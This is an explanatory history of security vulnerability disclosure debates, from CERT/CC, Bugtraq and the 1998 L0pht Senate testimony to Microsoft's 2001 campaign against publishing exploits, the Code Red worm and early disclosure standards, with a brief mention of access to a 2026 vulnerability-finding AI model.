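# Security researchers in policy debates: from vulnerability disclosure in the 1990s to access to frontier AI

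## How software flaws are found, reported and used

A software vulnerability is a mistake in a program that lets someone break its security, for instance by reading private files or taking control of the machine. Security researchers look for such mistakes. Some work for software companies or universities, others hunt on their own for money or reputation, and their findings are as useful to people who attack computers as to people who defend them. Since the 1990s researchers have argued with software companies and governments over who may learn of a vulnerability, when anyone may publish it, and who may hold the tools that make use of it. In 2026 the argument spread to artificial intelligence. That April the AI company Anthropic gave a small group of large firms a model that finds and exploits vulnerabilities with little human help, while independent researchers got no access, as Mosk (2026)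 recounts in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*

The vendor is the company or project that makes a program and has to repair it. In open-source projects, where anyone can read the code, the people who do this are called maintainers. A patch is the repair. An exploit is code or a procedure that makes use of a vulnerability. A zero-day is a vulnerability for which the vendor has not yet released a patch, often because the vendor does not know about it.

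People use the term "zero-day" loosely. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), an American body that handles vulnerability reports, lists several meanings in *Improving Definitions of Common Terms*. Some people call a vulnerability a zero-day if it becomes public before the vendor knows about it, and others if it becomes public before a fix exists. The US government's definition covers vulnerabilities that neither the vendor nor the public knows about.

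### One flaw from mistake to repair

Suppose a small company sells a file server that 20,000 offices use to share documents. In 2021 one of its programmers adds a feature for sending links to outsiders and forgets to include a security check. Anyone who words a request in a certain way can now fetch any document without a password. Nobody notices the mistake for three years, and it does no harm in that time.

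In 2024 a researcher testing a copy of the server at home sends some odd requests, and the server returns a document. The researcher could now protect any server they run, or rob 20,000 offices, but cannot tell whether someone else found the flaw first. Attackers sometimes exploit flaws long before anyone discloses them. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy's *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (2026) cites work by Bilge and Dumitraş, who searched records from 11 million computers and identified 18 vulnerabilities that attackers had used before disclosure. Those attacks had run for 312 days on average, and the longest for 30 months.

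To confirm the finding and convince the company, the researcher writes a ten-line script that fetches one document. This script is an exploit, and a thief could use it too.

The researcher then emails a report to the company, whose engineers have to confirm that the problem is real and rank it against their other work. CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell* calls these steps validation and prioritisation. The company gains most at this stage, because it can start on a repair and its reputation stays intact as long as the flaw remains secret. The 20,000 offices gain nothing yet. If the email leaks, or a criminal finds the same flaw, an attacker could exploit it before the offices have a repair.

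The engineers add the missing check and release a new version. Anyone who compares the old code with the new can then work back to the flaw. The comparison is easy in open-source software, so maintainers have an awkward choice. Labelling the change as a security fix alerts attackers, but releasing it quietly gives users no particular reason to update quickly. *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation* (2026) examined this in Maven, a large collection of packages for the Java programming language. Quiet fixes were no more likely than open ones to be available in a release by the time the vulnerability appeared in the US national database (81.6% compared with 82.8%).

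Next the company and the researcher publish an advisory, and the flaw receives a number in CVE, the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. An office manager who reads the advisory can install the new version or switch off the link feature, but attackers can also learn from it where to look. For the 18 vulnerabilities in Bilge and Dumitraş's sample, the volume of attacks rose by as much as 100,000-fold after disclosure. The sample was small, and it was unusual because attackers already had every one of those flaws before disclosure. Most vulnerabilities seem to attract no attacks. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy worked with a catalogue of 418,263 CVE records and found evidence of exploitation for only 3,758 vulnerabilities, though they warn that a lack of evidence does not prove that nobody attacked.

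A fix reduces the danger only when organisations install it, and many are slow to do so. Richard Pethia, the head of CERT/CC, told a US Senate subcommittee in 1996 that organisations often left patches uninstalled because the work was too complex or took too much time. Some flaws are never fixed, because the vendor has closed down or stopped supporting the product. Security specialists call these "forever days".

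Very little of this process is recorded publicly. Nobody outside an office knows when it installed a patch. Among the 3,758 exploited vulnerabilities they studied, Bonhomme and Dulaunoy found none with a recorded date for when the vendor first learned of the problem. When a researcher complains that a company failed to act on a report for months, outsiders usually have only the two parties' accounts.

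### What the finder can do

With a working script in hand, the researcher has five main options.

The first option is to tell no one. CERT/CC's *Disclosure Choices* explains that some finders do this in the hope that attackers will never come across a flaw nobody talks about. Shepherd (2003), in *How do we define Responsible Disclosure?*, objects that nobody can check whether attackers already know about it. The vendor also doesn't fix a flaw it hasn't heard about. It is almost impossible to know whether silence usually works, because nobody sees the cases where it does.

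Researchers can also sell the flaws they find. Many vendors run bug bounties, programmes that pay outsiders for valid reports, and by Mosk's count about 7,200 outside people and teams earned credit for at least one vulnerability in 2024. Finding flaws is skilled work, and researchers who get nothing for it may stop or look for another buyer. Those buyers include criminals and brokers who supply intelligence agencies, and they want the flaw to stay unfixed. Even a respectable firm's sales can spread knowledge of a flaw too widely. After repeated criticism in 2002, Internet Security Systems published a policy of telling its paying subscribers about a new vulnerability one day after telling the vendor. Shepherd asked what would stop an attacker from subscribing.

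A private report goes only to the vendor, which repairs the product and warns its customers directly. This works well enough for a specialised machine used in forty hospitals, but badly for software that anyone can download, since the vendor has no list of users to warn. Private reporting also relies on the vendor's goodwill, because a company that faces no publication date can delay the repair indefinitely.

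In coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the vendor first and publishes once a fix is out or a deadline has passed. People used to call this "responsible disclosure", a name many researchers reject because it implies that anyone who does otherwise is irresponsible. If a fix is ready in time, users get the warning and the patch together. Until then, they run a program that others know is flawed, and cannot take even simple precautions because they do not know about the flaw. A separate dispute arose over how long the wait should last, and how much the chance of someone else finding the same flaw should shorten it.

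Full disclosure means publishing all the details of a flaw immediately, often with an exploit, whether or not a fix exists. Its supporters argue that bad publicity pushes vendors to act, and that administrators need the details to test their own machines or turn off the vulnerable part. Critics object that attackers can start work on an attack at the same moment as the vendor starts work on a repair, and that a published exploit lets people carry out attacks they could never have written themselves. Some critics went further and called the pressure on vendors a form of extortion, according to *From subversives to CEOs*, Goerzen and Coleman's history of 1990s hackers.

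Whether to publish a flaw depends largely on whether attackers already know about it, and the finder doesn't have that information. If attackers already know, secrecy mainly protects the vendor, but otherwise publication reveals the flaw to them. People who disagree about disclosure are often making different guesses about what attackers know.

### CERT/CC, Bugtraq and the other parties

Finders and vendors sometimes communicate through a coordinator, who can also check the report and bring in other vendors whose products share the flaw. CERT/CC, which was created in response to an emergency, was the model for this role.

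On 2 November 1988, a self-copying program written by a Cornell graduate student began to spread across the internet. Later known as the Morris worm, it got into computers by exploiting flaws in Unix systems and guessing passwords. Claims Journal (2015) puts the number of infected computers at about 6,000. The network became so clogged that a warning from Harvard took 26 hours to reach MIT, three miles away, according to Communications of the ACM's *Computer Security*. Two scientists at DARPA, the US military's research agency, spent the next three days helping universities check and share each other's repairs, then proposed a standing team for this work. Within two weeks of the outbreak, DARPA had agreed to set one up at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. DARPA's press release that December (1988) described the new Computer Emergency Response Team as a focal point for finding and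 repairing vulnerabilities as well as for emergencies.

William Scherlis, one of the two scientists, told Communications of the ACM that the founders wanted a place where institutions could share things they might not want made public. By 1996 this had become a rule that, unless there was a major threat, CERT/CC published nothing about a vulnerability until a repair or workaround existed. Pethia defended the rule to the senators. He said intruders formed a close community, with its own publications and conferences, and passed exploits around quickly, while administrators were overworked and could hardly keep up with security news, let alone write their own patches.

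The same facts can support the opposite policy, because if intruders already trade the details, a vague advisory withholds them only from administrators. CERT/CC also published far fewer advisories than it received reports. By Pethia's figures, it received about 35 new vulnerability reports a quarter in 1995, or about 140 over the year, and the list attached to his testimony shows 18 numbered advisories for that year. Some reports were surely duplicates or mistakes, and one advisory can cover several flaws, but researchers still had reason to wonder what had happened to the reports they sent in.

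Scott Chasin started the Bugtraq mailing list on 5 November 1993. Exploits had already circulated on older lists, and many people traded flaws in secret. Bugtraq was open to anyone, and at first nobody vetted the messages. The welcome text sent to new subscribers described the list as a place for detailed discussion of Unix security holes: "what they are, how to exploit ..." (Bugtraq, 1995).

The archive's first message, posted eleven days after the launch, was about a recent CERT advisory on a flaw in xterm, a common Unix program. The poster, Peter Shipley, explained how to exploit the flaw, which the advisory had not done. Bartholomew (1993), a reader at the University of Florida, thanked Shipley for giving exactly the information he wanted "without a bunch of legal noise". He also wished for posts that people could paste straight into an automated testing system. He saw exploits as a way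 to check whether his own machines were safe.

Not everyone who cared about security wanted the details of flaws published immediately. *The Beginning Wasn't Full-Disclosure*, a post on the security blog flyingpenguin, reproduces a December 1994 message from someone who had reported a flaw to CERT and refused to post the details. He asked for patience while the fix reached administrators in distant places and other vendors checked their own code. He also distrusted some of the people asking for the details, whom he took for former criminals posing as respectable. He had a point that the community was mixed. Goerzen and Coleman found that NASA staff and underground hackers talked to each other on the Bugtraq mailing list from the start, and they credit the list with helping to create the "security researcher" as someone companies might listen to and later hire.

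Locksmiths had much the same quarrel in the 1850s, after the American Alfred Hobbs picked the best English locks at the Great Exhibition in London. Hobbs and Dodd, in *Rudimentary Treatise on the Construction of Locks* (1853), defended open discussion by arguing that "Rogues are very keen in their profession" and already knew the tricks. But according to a passage in Price's *A treatise on fire & thief-proof depositories and locks and keys*, very few people had known the method, fortunately, until Hobbs taught it to every lock-picker in England.

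Governments defend their own networks, and the US government paid for CERT/CC. But government spies and soldiers also use unpatched flaws to break into other people's networks. The United States has a formal procedure, the equities process, for deciding whether to disclose a vulnerability it knows of or keep it for its own use.

The first question in any dispute is who decides. Jeff Moss, the founder of the hacker conference DEF CON, wrote in a post welcoming the relaunch of Bugtraq (2026) last August, "I believe the bug belongs to the finder". A vendor with a half-finished patch would answer differently, and so would an intelligence agency. The second question is what evidence the decision rests on, when nobody can see who else knows about the flaw and vendors rarely publish the dates that matter. The third is who bears the risk if the decision is wrong. In the case of the file server, it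 is the 20,000 offices, which did not write the faulty code and had no say in when to publish the flaw.

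## The L0pht hackers before the US Senate, 1998

On 19 May 1998 seven members of the L0pht (pronounced "loft"), a Boston-area hacker group, told a US Senate committee that software companies should be liable when their insecure products fail. The hearing is famous for their boast that they could make the internet unusable within 30 minutes. Most of the transcript, printed as the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs' *Weak Computer Security in Government* (1998), covers other subjects, including complaints about vendors and CERT/CC.

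People often call the L0pht hearing the first congressional hearing on cybersecurity. The National Security Archive (2019), which publishes government records, notes that Congress had already held hearings on narrower computer security questions. Pethia had defended CERT/CC's secrecy to senators two years earlier. In 1998, senators also heard from people who published flaws.

### The witnesses and their handles

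The L0pht began in 1992 as a storage room. Brian Oblivion's wife wanted his electronics out of the kitchen, so he rented space in a Boston warehouse and found others to share the cost. By 1998 the group had published at least 19 security advisories, and companies including Microsoft and Sun had released patches in response. All seven members had day jobs and paid for the equipment themselves.

The L0pht's best-known program, L0phtCrack, recovered passwords from Microsoft's Windows NT. Weld Pond told the senators that experts had expected this to take thousands of years, but L0phtCrack did it in days or sometimes hours. Military and corporate security staff used it to find weak passwords on their own systems.

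The witnesses gave only their hacker handles: Mudge, Weld Pond, Kingpin, Space Rogue, Brian Oblivion, John Tan and Stefan von Neumann. (Stefan von Neumann is not Peter Neumann, the computer scientist at the research institute SRI International who testified just before them.) The committee's chairman, Fred Thompson, said the handles were necessary because of the sensitivity of the group's work. In an oral history published by the security news site Decipher, Weld Pond recalled that Mudge had made them a condition of testifying. Space Rogue suspected they were mostly for show, since the government must have run background checks before letting seven strangers into the Senate.

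Nobody seems certain who first suggested inviting the L0pht hackers. Weld Pond had heard it was Richard Clarke, a White House security official. Mudge said he turned down several approaches because the group distrusted the government. He changed his mind, he said, when Clarke and others told him they wanted to raise public awareness and offered to go over the questions beforehand. One of Thompson's staff then visited the group's workshop in Watertown, near Boston.

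Some officials already knew the group. Mudge told the committee that he had taught a course for NASA and would soon teach at the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's electronic spying agency. Senator John Glenn thought he had met a couple of the witnesses some years before.

### Complaints about vendors and CERT/CC

Mudge said many companies had repaired their software only after the L0pht publicized the flaws, because ignoring a problem was cheaper. Weld Pond said a customer who called a vendor to report a break-in might receive a fix that the vendor had not released to anyone else, and that other customers would learn of the flaw only when enough people had complained. Space Rogue contrasted this with Volkswagen, which had just written to all 8,500 American buyers of its new Beetle after finding a possible fault in three cars.

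Mudge was harsher about CERT/CC, saying that its habit of keeping flaws secret had made it "more detrimental than beneficial by a long shot". He made the usual argument for full disclosure, that administrators need the details to protect their machines, and admitted that the details also help attackers. Nobody from CERT/CC testified that day to give its side.

L0pht's members wrote in their disclosure policy that vendors should get advance notice so they could prepare a fix, but must not hold up the announcement, and that full details should follow within a short time. This is close to coordinated disclosure with a deadline, but in practice the group was often less patient. Christien Rioux, a L0pht member who did not testify, told Dark Reading in *'L0pht' Reunion on Tap* that they went public right away because they assumed the company would not care. About a decade later, he thought publishing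 a zero-day exploit was "a little unethical".

The witnesses also blamed the government. They said export limits on encryption gave companies a reason to leave it out of their products. They also objected to a law on cellular phones that restricted radio scanners. Criminals were copying the identifying codes that phones broadcast without protection and using them to make calls on other people's accounts. The group argued that encrypting the signal would have stopped this, and that the law instead left the signal open and made criminals of hobbyists and researchers who owned the equipment to study it.

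The group also objected to secrecy inside government. Through their day jobs, members had supplied much of the material for a Defense Department study of attacks that knock networks out of service. Mudge said most of this material was already public, but the findings were "instantly classified", so the people running the networks at risk could not read them.

Much of this evidence was anecdotal. For instance, the members gave no data for their claim that patches usually came about six months after attackers learned of a flaw. In one telling case from their own work, they tested a large, unnamed security auditing firm and broke into its financial computers on the first day. The firm left the holes open and went on selling audits. Some of the members' employers had also asked them to keep quiet about flaws because the employers feared losing favour with Microsoft.

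The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, provided better evidence in reports that the committee released at the end of the hearing. GAO testers got into the State Department's networks through dial-in modems and talked an employee into revealing her password. In one unlocked office they found a password taped to a computer. The Federal Aviation Administration had analysed the risks to only 3 of its 90 air traffic control systems. But the testers could not get in through the State Department's internet connection, which is hard to reconcile with the L0pht's statement that internet security was almost non-existent.

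### The 30-minute claim

Thompson asked whether the seven could make the internet unusable for the whole country within 30 minutes. Mudge said yes, and that one of them could do it "with just a few packets" (small bundles of data). He said the attack would cut the big network companies off from each other, so that AT&T's customers could not reach MCI's, and that people would need a few days to work out what had happened.

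According to Space Rogue, the attack used a flaw in the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP), which the networks that make up the internet use to announce which addresses they can reach. If those announcements stop or are false, other networks may no longer have correct routes for their traffic.

Scott Bradner of the Internet Society, a body that supports internet standards, was doubtful. "Hyperbole is good for the soul," he told the Associated Press, in a report CBS News published as *Hackers*. He said the large providers had private links to each other that nobody could reach from the public network, so he thought an attacker might cause serious trouble in one part of the internet without bringing down the rest. The L0pht said it had confirmed the attack in its own laboratory, but the laboratory almost certainly could not have reproduced all those private links.

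It is also unclear whether the flaw was still unpatched. Space Rogue told Decipher that vendors had already patched it by the time of the hearing and that the press hadn't heard. The committee's web summary, *Weak Computer Security in the Government* (1998), says that nobody had done anything about the problem. Mudge told Senator Joseph Lieberman that providers could block the attack but would not, because inspecting each packet would slow their networks and lose them business. Space Rogue and Mudge may have been talking about different flaws, as Mudge said there were dozens of ways to do it. Or equipment makers may have issued a patch that the providers had not installed. If Space Rogue is right, the most quoted line of the hearing was out of date when Mudge said it, and the senators had no way to check.

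The claim got the group onto front pages and, as Space Rogue remembered it, into Conan O'Brien's television show. The members later complained in a letter to the committee that reporters had picked out the sensational phrases and missed the point.

### Who should pay for insecure software

The group's main proposal concerned software sellers' financial liability for flaws in their products. Software licences freed the seller from almost all responsibility, so a company whose online shop failed because of a flaw in Microsoft's software had to bear the loss itself. Weld Pond contrasted this with the bicycle-lock maker Kryptonite, which sold locks for $30 to $40 and would pay up to $1,000 towards a new bicycle if a thief defeated one.

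Lieberman asked the witnesses what Congress could do. They replied in the same letter that customers should be able to sue a vendor for security failures, and that vendors should have a legal duty to tell customers about vulnerabilities. The members expected the threat of lawsuits to make Microsoft strengthen its products fairly quickly.

When Senator Susan Collins asked Peter Neumann earlier that morning about making Microsoft and other manufacturers liable, he called liability "a real double-edged sword". An organisation that admits to a problem has to do something about it, so it may prefer not to know. He recalled asking a colonel at the Pentagon what he was doing about computer security. The colonel replied that the Air Force had no security problem, and explained that he would be in real trouble if he admitted to one. Neumann added that liability does not work while the whole industry's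 standards are low, presumably because a company can defend itself by showing that it did what other companies did.

Thompson, a lawyer, was unconvinced. "One class action lawsuit could change that kind of thinking," he said, and Neumann agreed. Thompson also wondered whether the existing law on negligence and fraud might be enough once a large company had suffered a big loss.

Neumann's objection is strongest against a rule that punishes vendors only for flaws they know about, because such a rule rewards them for not looking. The duty to warn customers has the same weakness. To enforce it, a customer would have to prove when the vendor learned of the flaw, and vendors rarely publish that date. A dated report from an outside researcher could supply the proof, but this would give nervous vendors another reason to discourage such reports. Making vendors pay for the harm whether or not they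 knew of the flaw would remove the advantage of ignorance, but it would be expensive and hard on small companies and unpaid maintainers. Nobody at the hearing examined these choices in detail.

The L0pht also wanted an independent laboratory with access to source code to test all software meant for public networks. Even a small change would require a new test. The members had conceded in their written statement that testing would be slow and costly and that few people had the skill to do it. They did not mention that retesting after every change would delay security patches.

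### After the hearing

The senators were delighted with their witnesses. Glenn called them "white hats", and Lieberman compared them to Paul Revere and to Rachel Carson, who had warned the public about pesticides. Officials had consulted hackers quietly before, but these senators thanked them in public and asked for their advice on legislation.

In February 2000, Mudge was invited to the White House for a photo opportunity with President Clinton, according to Corcoran's *From the L0pht to the West Wing* (2001). At the end of that month, he was on the witness list for a joint House and Senate hearing, along with an FBI director and executives from Amazon and Microsoft (House of Representatives, *Internet Denial of Service Attacks and the Federal Response*, 2000). He still went by "Mudge" and was now vice president of research and development at the company @stake.

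The L0pht had merged into @stake, a security consultancy backed by the investment firm Battery Ventures, that January. Cambridge Technology Partners had earlier negotiated to buy the group and let it test the company's security during the talks. Members told Decipher, in *Nothing's Going to Last Forever* (2025), that they got into an executive's voicemail and heard how much the company was willing to pay. When they presented their findings, the company broke off contact.

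Some hackers called the merger a sell-out. Weld Pond had hoped to continue the L0pht's research as a full-time job, but found that hardly anyone paid for research then. The new management fired Space Rogue, and Symantec, a large security company, bought @stake in 2004 (Fisher, 2004, *Symantec Buys Security Consulting Pioneer @stake*). Menn (2019), in *Hitting the Books*, still credits @stake with setting an important precedent that outsiders could go into big companies and make their products safer.

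The biographies for a conference talk, Wysopal (2018), *The L0pht Testimony, 20 Years Later*, describe several members' later careers. Chris Wysopal, known as Weld Pond, founded the software-testing company Veracode with Rioux, using technology developed at @stake. In 2026 he signed the security researchers' letter about the export order against two Anthropic models. Peiter Zatko, known as Mudge, joined the Defense Department's research agency DARPA in 2010 and redirected its work on computer security. He later worked at Google and set up the non-profit Cyber-ITL at the White House's request.

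On 22 May 2018 these two returned to Congress with Kingpin (Joe Grand) and Space Rogue (Cris Thomas) for a public briefing. They agreed that security had improved a good deal. Mudge said in The Parallax's *20 years on, L0pht hackers return to D.C. with dire warnings* that exploits for the main operating systems had become rare enough to sell for hundreds of thousands of dollars. Companies that once threatened researchers with lawsuits now paid them bounties. The United States had also relaxed its encryption export rules in 2000.

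The hackers' larger requests had not been met. Mudge still wanted a public body to publish the equivalent of crash-test results for software, and he was still asking why the government had left BGP's safety almost entirely to the market. Weld Pond told Decipher that work on a more secure BGP had started after the 1998 hearing, but that nobody had deployed the result. Thomas complained in Duo Security's *Time and the L0pht March On* that the industry had repeated its old mistakes on phones and then on household devices.

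Instead of liability, Mudge and Weld Pond now backed a more modest rule requiring vendors to list the components and tools used to build a product, so that buyers could judge it. Thomas thought regulators such as the Federal Trade Commission might not need new legislation if they enforced existing law more strictly.

In 1998 Thompson asked what a foreign government could do if it hired a group like the L0pht, and Space Rogue answered, "We would be in trouble." Weld Pond later admitted that he had misjudged this threat. He said it had seemed theoretical to him then, but by 2018 such attacks were happening constantly. Grand, who had testified as Kingpin, was worried about legal risks. He now had children and did not want to go to jail, and he thought the risk of lawsuits had made some security research more dangerous than it was in 1998.

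## The fight over publishing exploits, 2000 to 2004

In October 2001 Scott Culp, the manager of Microsoft's Security Response Center, accused security researchers of arming criminals. Five worms, or self-copying programs, had spread across the internet within a year. Culp argued in *It's Time to End Information Anarchy* (2001) that the people who wrote the worms had needed help, and that researchers had provided it by publishing exploits. The L0pht hackers had told the Senate that vendors repaired their software only after someone publicized the flaws. Culp did not object to publicizing a flaw's existence, but he wanted researchers to stop explaining how to exploit it.

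### Culp's argument

The worms were Code Red, Lion, Sadmind, Ramen and Nimda. Culp admitted that none of them could have worked without flaws in Windows, Linux and Solaris, but he thought software this complex would always have flaws, so people had to handle information about those flaws carefully. He used "information anarchy" to mean publishing step-by-step attack instructions without regard to how anyone might use them. He said such instructions had been public for every flaw the worms exploited. In some cases the worms used the same code and file names as the published instructions.

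Culp then answered the usual defences of publication. Supporters said administrators needed the details to protect their machines. He replied that they needed a patch or a workaround, which they could apply without understanding the attack, just as people take aspirin without knowing how to cause a headache. Supporters also said publication pushed users to act. But vendors had released patches for all these flaws before the worms appeared, in some cases a year earlier, and few people had installed them.

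The last defence was that publication put pressure on vendors. Culp answered that a vendor's first duty was to its customers. He said that if openness about flaws always led to attacks, vendors would have to "find other ways to protect their customers", but he did not say what these were.

He wanted anyone who found a flaw to tell the vendor, wait for the patch, and then publish only which products were affected, how serious the flaw was and what users should do. He said most researchers already worked this way. He told Lemos (2001), in *Security woes*, that Microsoft was asking for self-restraint and did not want laws against posting exploits. He expected fewer worms, because novices would find them harder to build, but he did not expect them to stop.

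Culp overstated his evidence when he told Lemos that the five worms settled the old debate "with actual data and conclusively". He had picked worms that spread, and all five turned out to have used published exploits. He did not count published exploits that led to no attack, or break-ins that used unpublished flaws. His point about patches also weakens his case a little, because if users leave a patch uninstalled for a year, attackers have a year to study it and work out the flaw themselves.

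### Replies from Schneier, Weld Pond and others

Bruce Schneier, the founder of the security company Counterpane, replied the next month in his newsletter, *Crypto-Gram* (Schneier 2001). He described a graph of the danger from one flaw over time. The danger is small while nobody knows about the flaw. It grows as word spreads, jumps when someone writes a tool that unskilled people can run, and falls after the patch comes out, though never to zero. He called the area under this curve the "window of exposure". Culp hoped to shrink it by limiting what people knew, while Schneier hoped to do so by making the vendor fix the flaw sooner.

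Schneier thought vendors would fix flaws quickly only if researchers published the details. A vendor could deny a vague report, and could call a technical one "theoretical" if it came without code. He accused Microsoft of doing both. Other people also needed the code to check that a patch worked, which Culp's aspirin comparison leaves out. An administrator who installs a faulty patch and can't test it will think the machine is safe.

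Culp had compared publishing exploits to shouting "fire" in a crowded cinema, and Schneier answered that there was a fire. But he agreed with much of the essay. He wanted researchers to give vendors a few weeks' notice, and to keep quiet about flaws in critical systems, such as air traffic control, that nobody could easily fix. He also called it irresponsible, and possibly criminal, to distribute easy-to-use exploits. He defended demonstration code, which proves that a flaw is real. But a skilled programmer can turn a demonstration into an easy-to-use tool and give it away.

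Weld Pond of the L0pht had defended full disclosure a year before Culp's essay, in ZDNet's *Do security holes demand full disclosure?* He was responding to a speech at the Black Hat security conference in 2000 in which Marcus Ranum, the head of a security company, had attacked the practice. Weld Pond said that Microsoft and Lotus had recently taken only two weeks to fix the flaws he reported. Researchers who did not intend to publish told him that vendors treated them very differently. The L0pht's fame may partly explain the difference, but his account is better evidence than Schneier's general impression that vendors had improved.

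Weld Pond granted that ending full disclosure would mean fewer teenage vandals. He was more worried about attackers who could find flaws themselves or buy them, because they could use each flaw for months if researchers stopped publishing. He also conceded that publishing flaws had only a limited effect on whether users installed patches.

In *Microsoft's Responsible Vulnerability Disclosure, The New Non-Issue*, Brian Martin, writing as Jericho (2001), called Microsoft's campaign a publicity stunt. His best example was Passport, Microsoft's service for logging in to many websites with one account. After the researcher Marc Slemko published an exploit for it, Microsoft fixed the problem in two days, though it had recently spent ten weeks on a different patch, which then crashed some machines. The comparison is a little unfair, because Microsoft ran Passport itself and could switch it off during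 repairs, while a Windows patch has to work on other people's computers, and they have to install it.

### Code Red as a test

Code Red is a good test of Culp's argument because the main dates are on record and the people involved argued about it in public. eEye Digital Security, a California security software company, found a flaw in Microsoft's IIS web server that could give an attacker complete control of the machine. eEye told Microsoft immediately and worked with it on a patch, according to *Another Vulnerability Discovered in IIS* (Olavsrud, 2001).

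On 18 June 2001, Microsoft issued a bulletin that thanked eEye for its help (Microsoft, 2001), and eEye published a more detailed advisory. *Code-Red* (Moore, Shannon and claffy), the main study of how the worm spread, dates the patch to 26 June, which would mean that eEye published eight days before the patch. That date seems to be a mistake, because Microsoft's bulletin is dated 18 June and *Security Firm Blamed For Code Red Costs* (McWilliams, 2001) also reported that the patch came out that day.

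On 19 June CERT/CC warned in *CERT Advisory CA-2001-13* (2001) that the details needed to write an exploit were already public. Two days later a Japanese enthusiast known as HighSpeed Junkie released a working one. Greene (2001) reported in *IIS buffer-overrun attack has been scripted* that the exploit reached a security mailing list on 27 June.

The worm appeared on 12 July, 24 days after the patch. It spread slowly at first because every copy tried the same list of addresses. On 19 July a version without this flaw began to spread, and Moore and colleagues counted more than 359,000 machines infected in under 14 hours.

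On 10 August Richard Smith of the Privacy Foundation blamed eEye in a message to the Bugtraq mailing list, *Can we afford full disclosure of security holes?* (Smith, 2001). He dismissed a widely quoted damage estimate of $2 billion as "total hype", but argued that even a hundredth of that sum was too much to pay for the details eEye published. He said eEye could have announced the flaw and told people where to find the patch, as Microsoft did.

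Marc Maiffret, eEye's "chief hacking officer", answered an hour and a half later. He said Code Red was a nearly identical copy of an April worm that had exploited a different, unpublished IIS flaw, so its author only had to adapt the earlier worm to the new flaw. He also said that HighSpeed Junkie's exploit was far more advanced than anything in eEye's advisory, and that the worm used none of eEye's techniques. He added that hackers could find a flaw anyway by comparing Microsoft's patched files with the old ones.

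Maiffret had his company's reputation to defend. If he was right, eEye's advisory mattered less than Smith thought, but Culp's complaint still stands, because HighSpeed Junkie's exploit had been public for three weeks when the worm appeared. HighSpeed Junkie may not have needed eEye's help, since Microsoft's own bulletin, which Smith held up as a model, named the faulty file and the kind of mistake in it. Publication probably made the worm appear sooner, but it is hard to say how much sooner, or whose publication was responsible.

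Maiffret also cited the April worm as an example of the harm secrecy does. Microsoft had not announced its fix for the flaw the worm exploited, so companies that made intrusion alarms did not know what to look for. If they had known, he argued, their products would have caught the worm in April. But according to McWilliams, the worm did not spread widely, which weakens Maiffret's argument.

The evidence on patching mostly supports Culp. From 24 July, Moore and colleagues checked 10,000 machines a day, chosen at random from those the Code Red worm had infected on 19 July. News reports covered the worm heavily and warned that it would return on 1 August, but the number of patched machines rose by only about 1.5% a day in the last week of July. The patched share doubled from 32% to 64% only after the worm had started spreading again.

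The sample covers only people who had not acted on a month of warnings, so users as a whole were presumably quicker. Moore and colleagues suspected that many of the infected machines were office computers whose users didn't know they were running a web server. Those users may not have known that eEye's advisory and Microsoft's bulletin applied to them.

### Attempts to write rules

By then a researcher known as Rain Forest Puppy had already published terms for dealing with vendors. He was a hacker and security consultant in his twenties, based in Chicago, whom Zetter (2001) interviewed for PC World. He was tired of vendors complaining, after he had published a flaw, that they never had a chance to fix it. In June 2000 he announced in *RFPolicy for vulnerability disclosure* (2000) that he would follow a written policy from then on, and he invited others to copy it.

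He revised it that October, after more than 400 suggestions, as *Full Disclosure Policy (RFPolicy) v2.0* (2000). A vendor had five working days to answer the first email, and he pointed out to vendors who wanted longer that they were not entitled to any time at all. The vendor then had to send an update at least once every five working days. The finder could publish if the vendor went silent, but was otherwise supposed to allow whatever time the repair needed, within reason. He expected vendors to credit the finder, and strongly discouraged finders from asking for money because it could look like extortion.

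RFPolicy did not address Culp's complaint, since, as Shepherd noted, it left the finder to decide whether to publish an exploit. It bound only its author, so nobody had to accept or reject it. In November 2000, Rain Forest Puppy told Bugtraq readers that the policy was just one suggested way to deal with a vendor and still had many shortcomings.

Microsoft preferred to write its own disclosure rules, and on 8 November 2001 it announced a coalition with five security firms: BindView, Foundstone, Guardent, Internet Security Systems and @stake, which had absorbed the L0pht. Poulsen (2001), in *Microsoft Reveals Anti-Disclosure Plan*, described it as a coalition against full disclosure. Members would keep the details of a flaw from the public for 30 days after the patch, but could share them with law enforcement and certain other groups during that time.

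Jericho asked what users were supposed to do if attackers began exploiting a flaw while everyone waited for the patch. He was also surprised that Chris Wysopal was speaking for the plan. Wysopal, also known as Weld Pond, had published the kind of tools and details that Microsoft now condemned, and had helped with the first version of RFPolicy. The security specialist Richard Forno wondered in The Register's *MS 'Security Framework' is another .NET vulnerability* whether companies had ignored RFPolicy because a hacker wrote it. He also reported that Elias Levy, a former moderator of Bugtraq, had compared the coalition to an "information cartel".

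In February 2002 Wysopal and Steve Christey of the research organisation MITRE proposed a set of rules to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. *Responsible Vulnerability Disclosure Process* (Christey and Wysopal, 2002) gave vendors seven days to acknowledge a report and 30 days to try to fix the flaw. A vendor that missed the 30-day deadline had to explain why, and the finder was supposed to allow more time if the vendor was acting in good faith. After the patch came out, the vendor could ask the finder to hold back the details for up to another 30 days.

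The draft grew out of discussions at Microsoft's conference, but it also placed obligations on vendors. They had to accept reports from people who were not customers and credit finders who followed the rules. Christey and Wysopal, like Maiffret, warned that attackers could work from the patch alone, so vendors should not assume that withholding details would prevent an exploit.

Georgi Guninski, a Bulgarian security consultant, rejected the draft on an IETF mailing list. He thought vendors would use it to call finders irresponsible and distract attention from their own "buggyware" (McWilliams, 2002, *Security Bug Disclosure Standard Dead In The Water*). Other critics found its definition of responsible disclosure too narrow (Fisher, 2002, *Security Proposal in Jeopardy*). Christey and Wysopal withdrew the draft on 18 March, after IETF members objected that it had nothing to do with technical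 protocols. Christey said that agreement on that point seemed impossible, whatever the draft's merits. He promised to find another forum for it or create one.

That September, eleven companies that sold software or security services founded the Organization for Internet Safety (OIS). According to Internet News' *New Industry Group to Pen Bug-Reporting Standards* (2002), the founders included Microsoft, Oracle, Symantec and all five security firms from the 2001 coalition. The following March, Fisher (2003) wrote in *OIS Tackles Vulnerability Reporting* that the group's plan would stay close to the withdrawn draft.

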